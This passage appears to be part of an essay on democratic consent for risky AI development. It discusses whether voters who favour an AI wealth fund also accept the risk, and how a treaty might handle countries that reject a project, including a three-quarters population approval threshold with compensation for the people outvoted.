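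Voters might support payment without accepting the risk. *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* (Tilo, 2026) reports that most Americans think AI companies should hand over half their stock, but someone can want a share of the industry's wealth and still oppose building dangerous systems. Before voting on the risk itself, people would need to know how large it was, how much they would receive and who would pay. If the money came from taxes, they would also need to know how much they would have left after paying those taxes.

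Countries would also have to agree on what happens if some vote no. If each vote bound only developers in that country, Americans could approve a project that everyone else had rejected. If any country could block a project, a single government could hold out for an enormous payment. A treaty could instead require approval from countries with three-quarters of the world's population. Up to two billion people could then face a danger their own countries had rejected, and the treaty would need to guarantee them at least as much money as people in the countries that voted yes.
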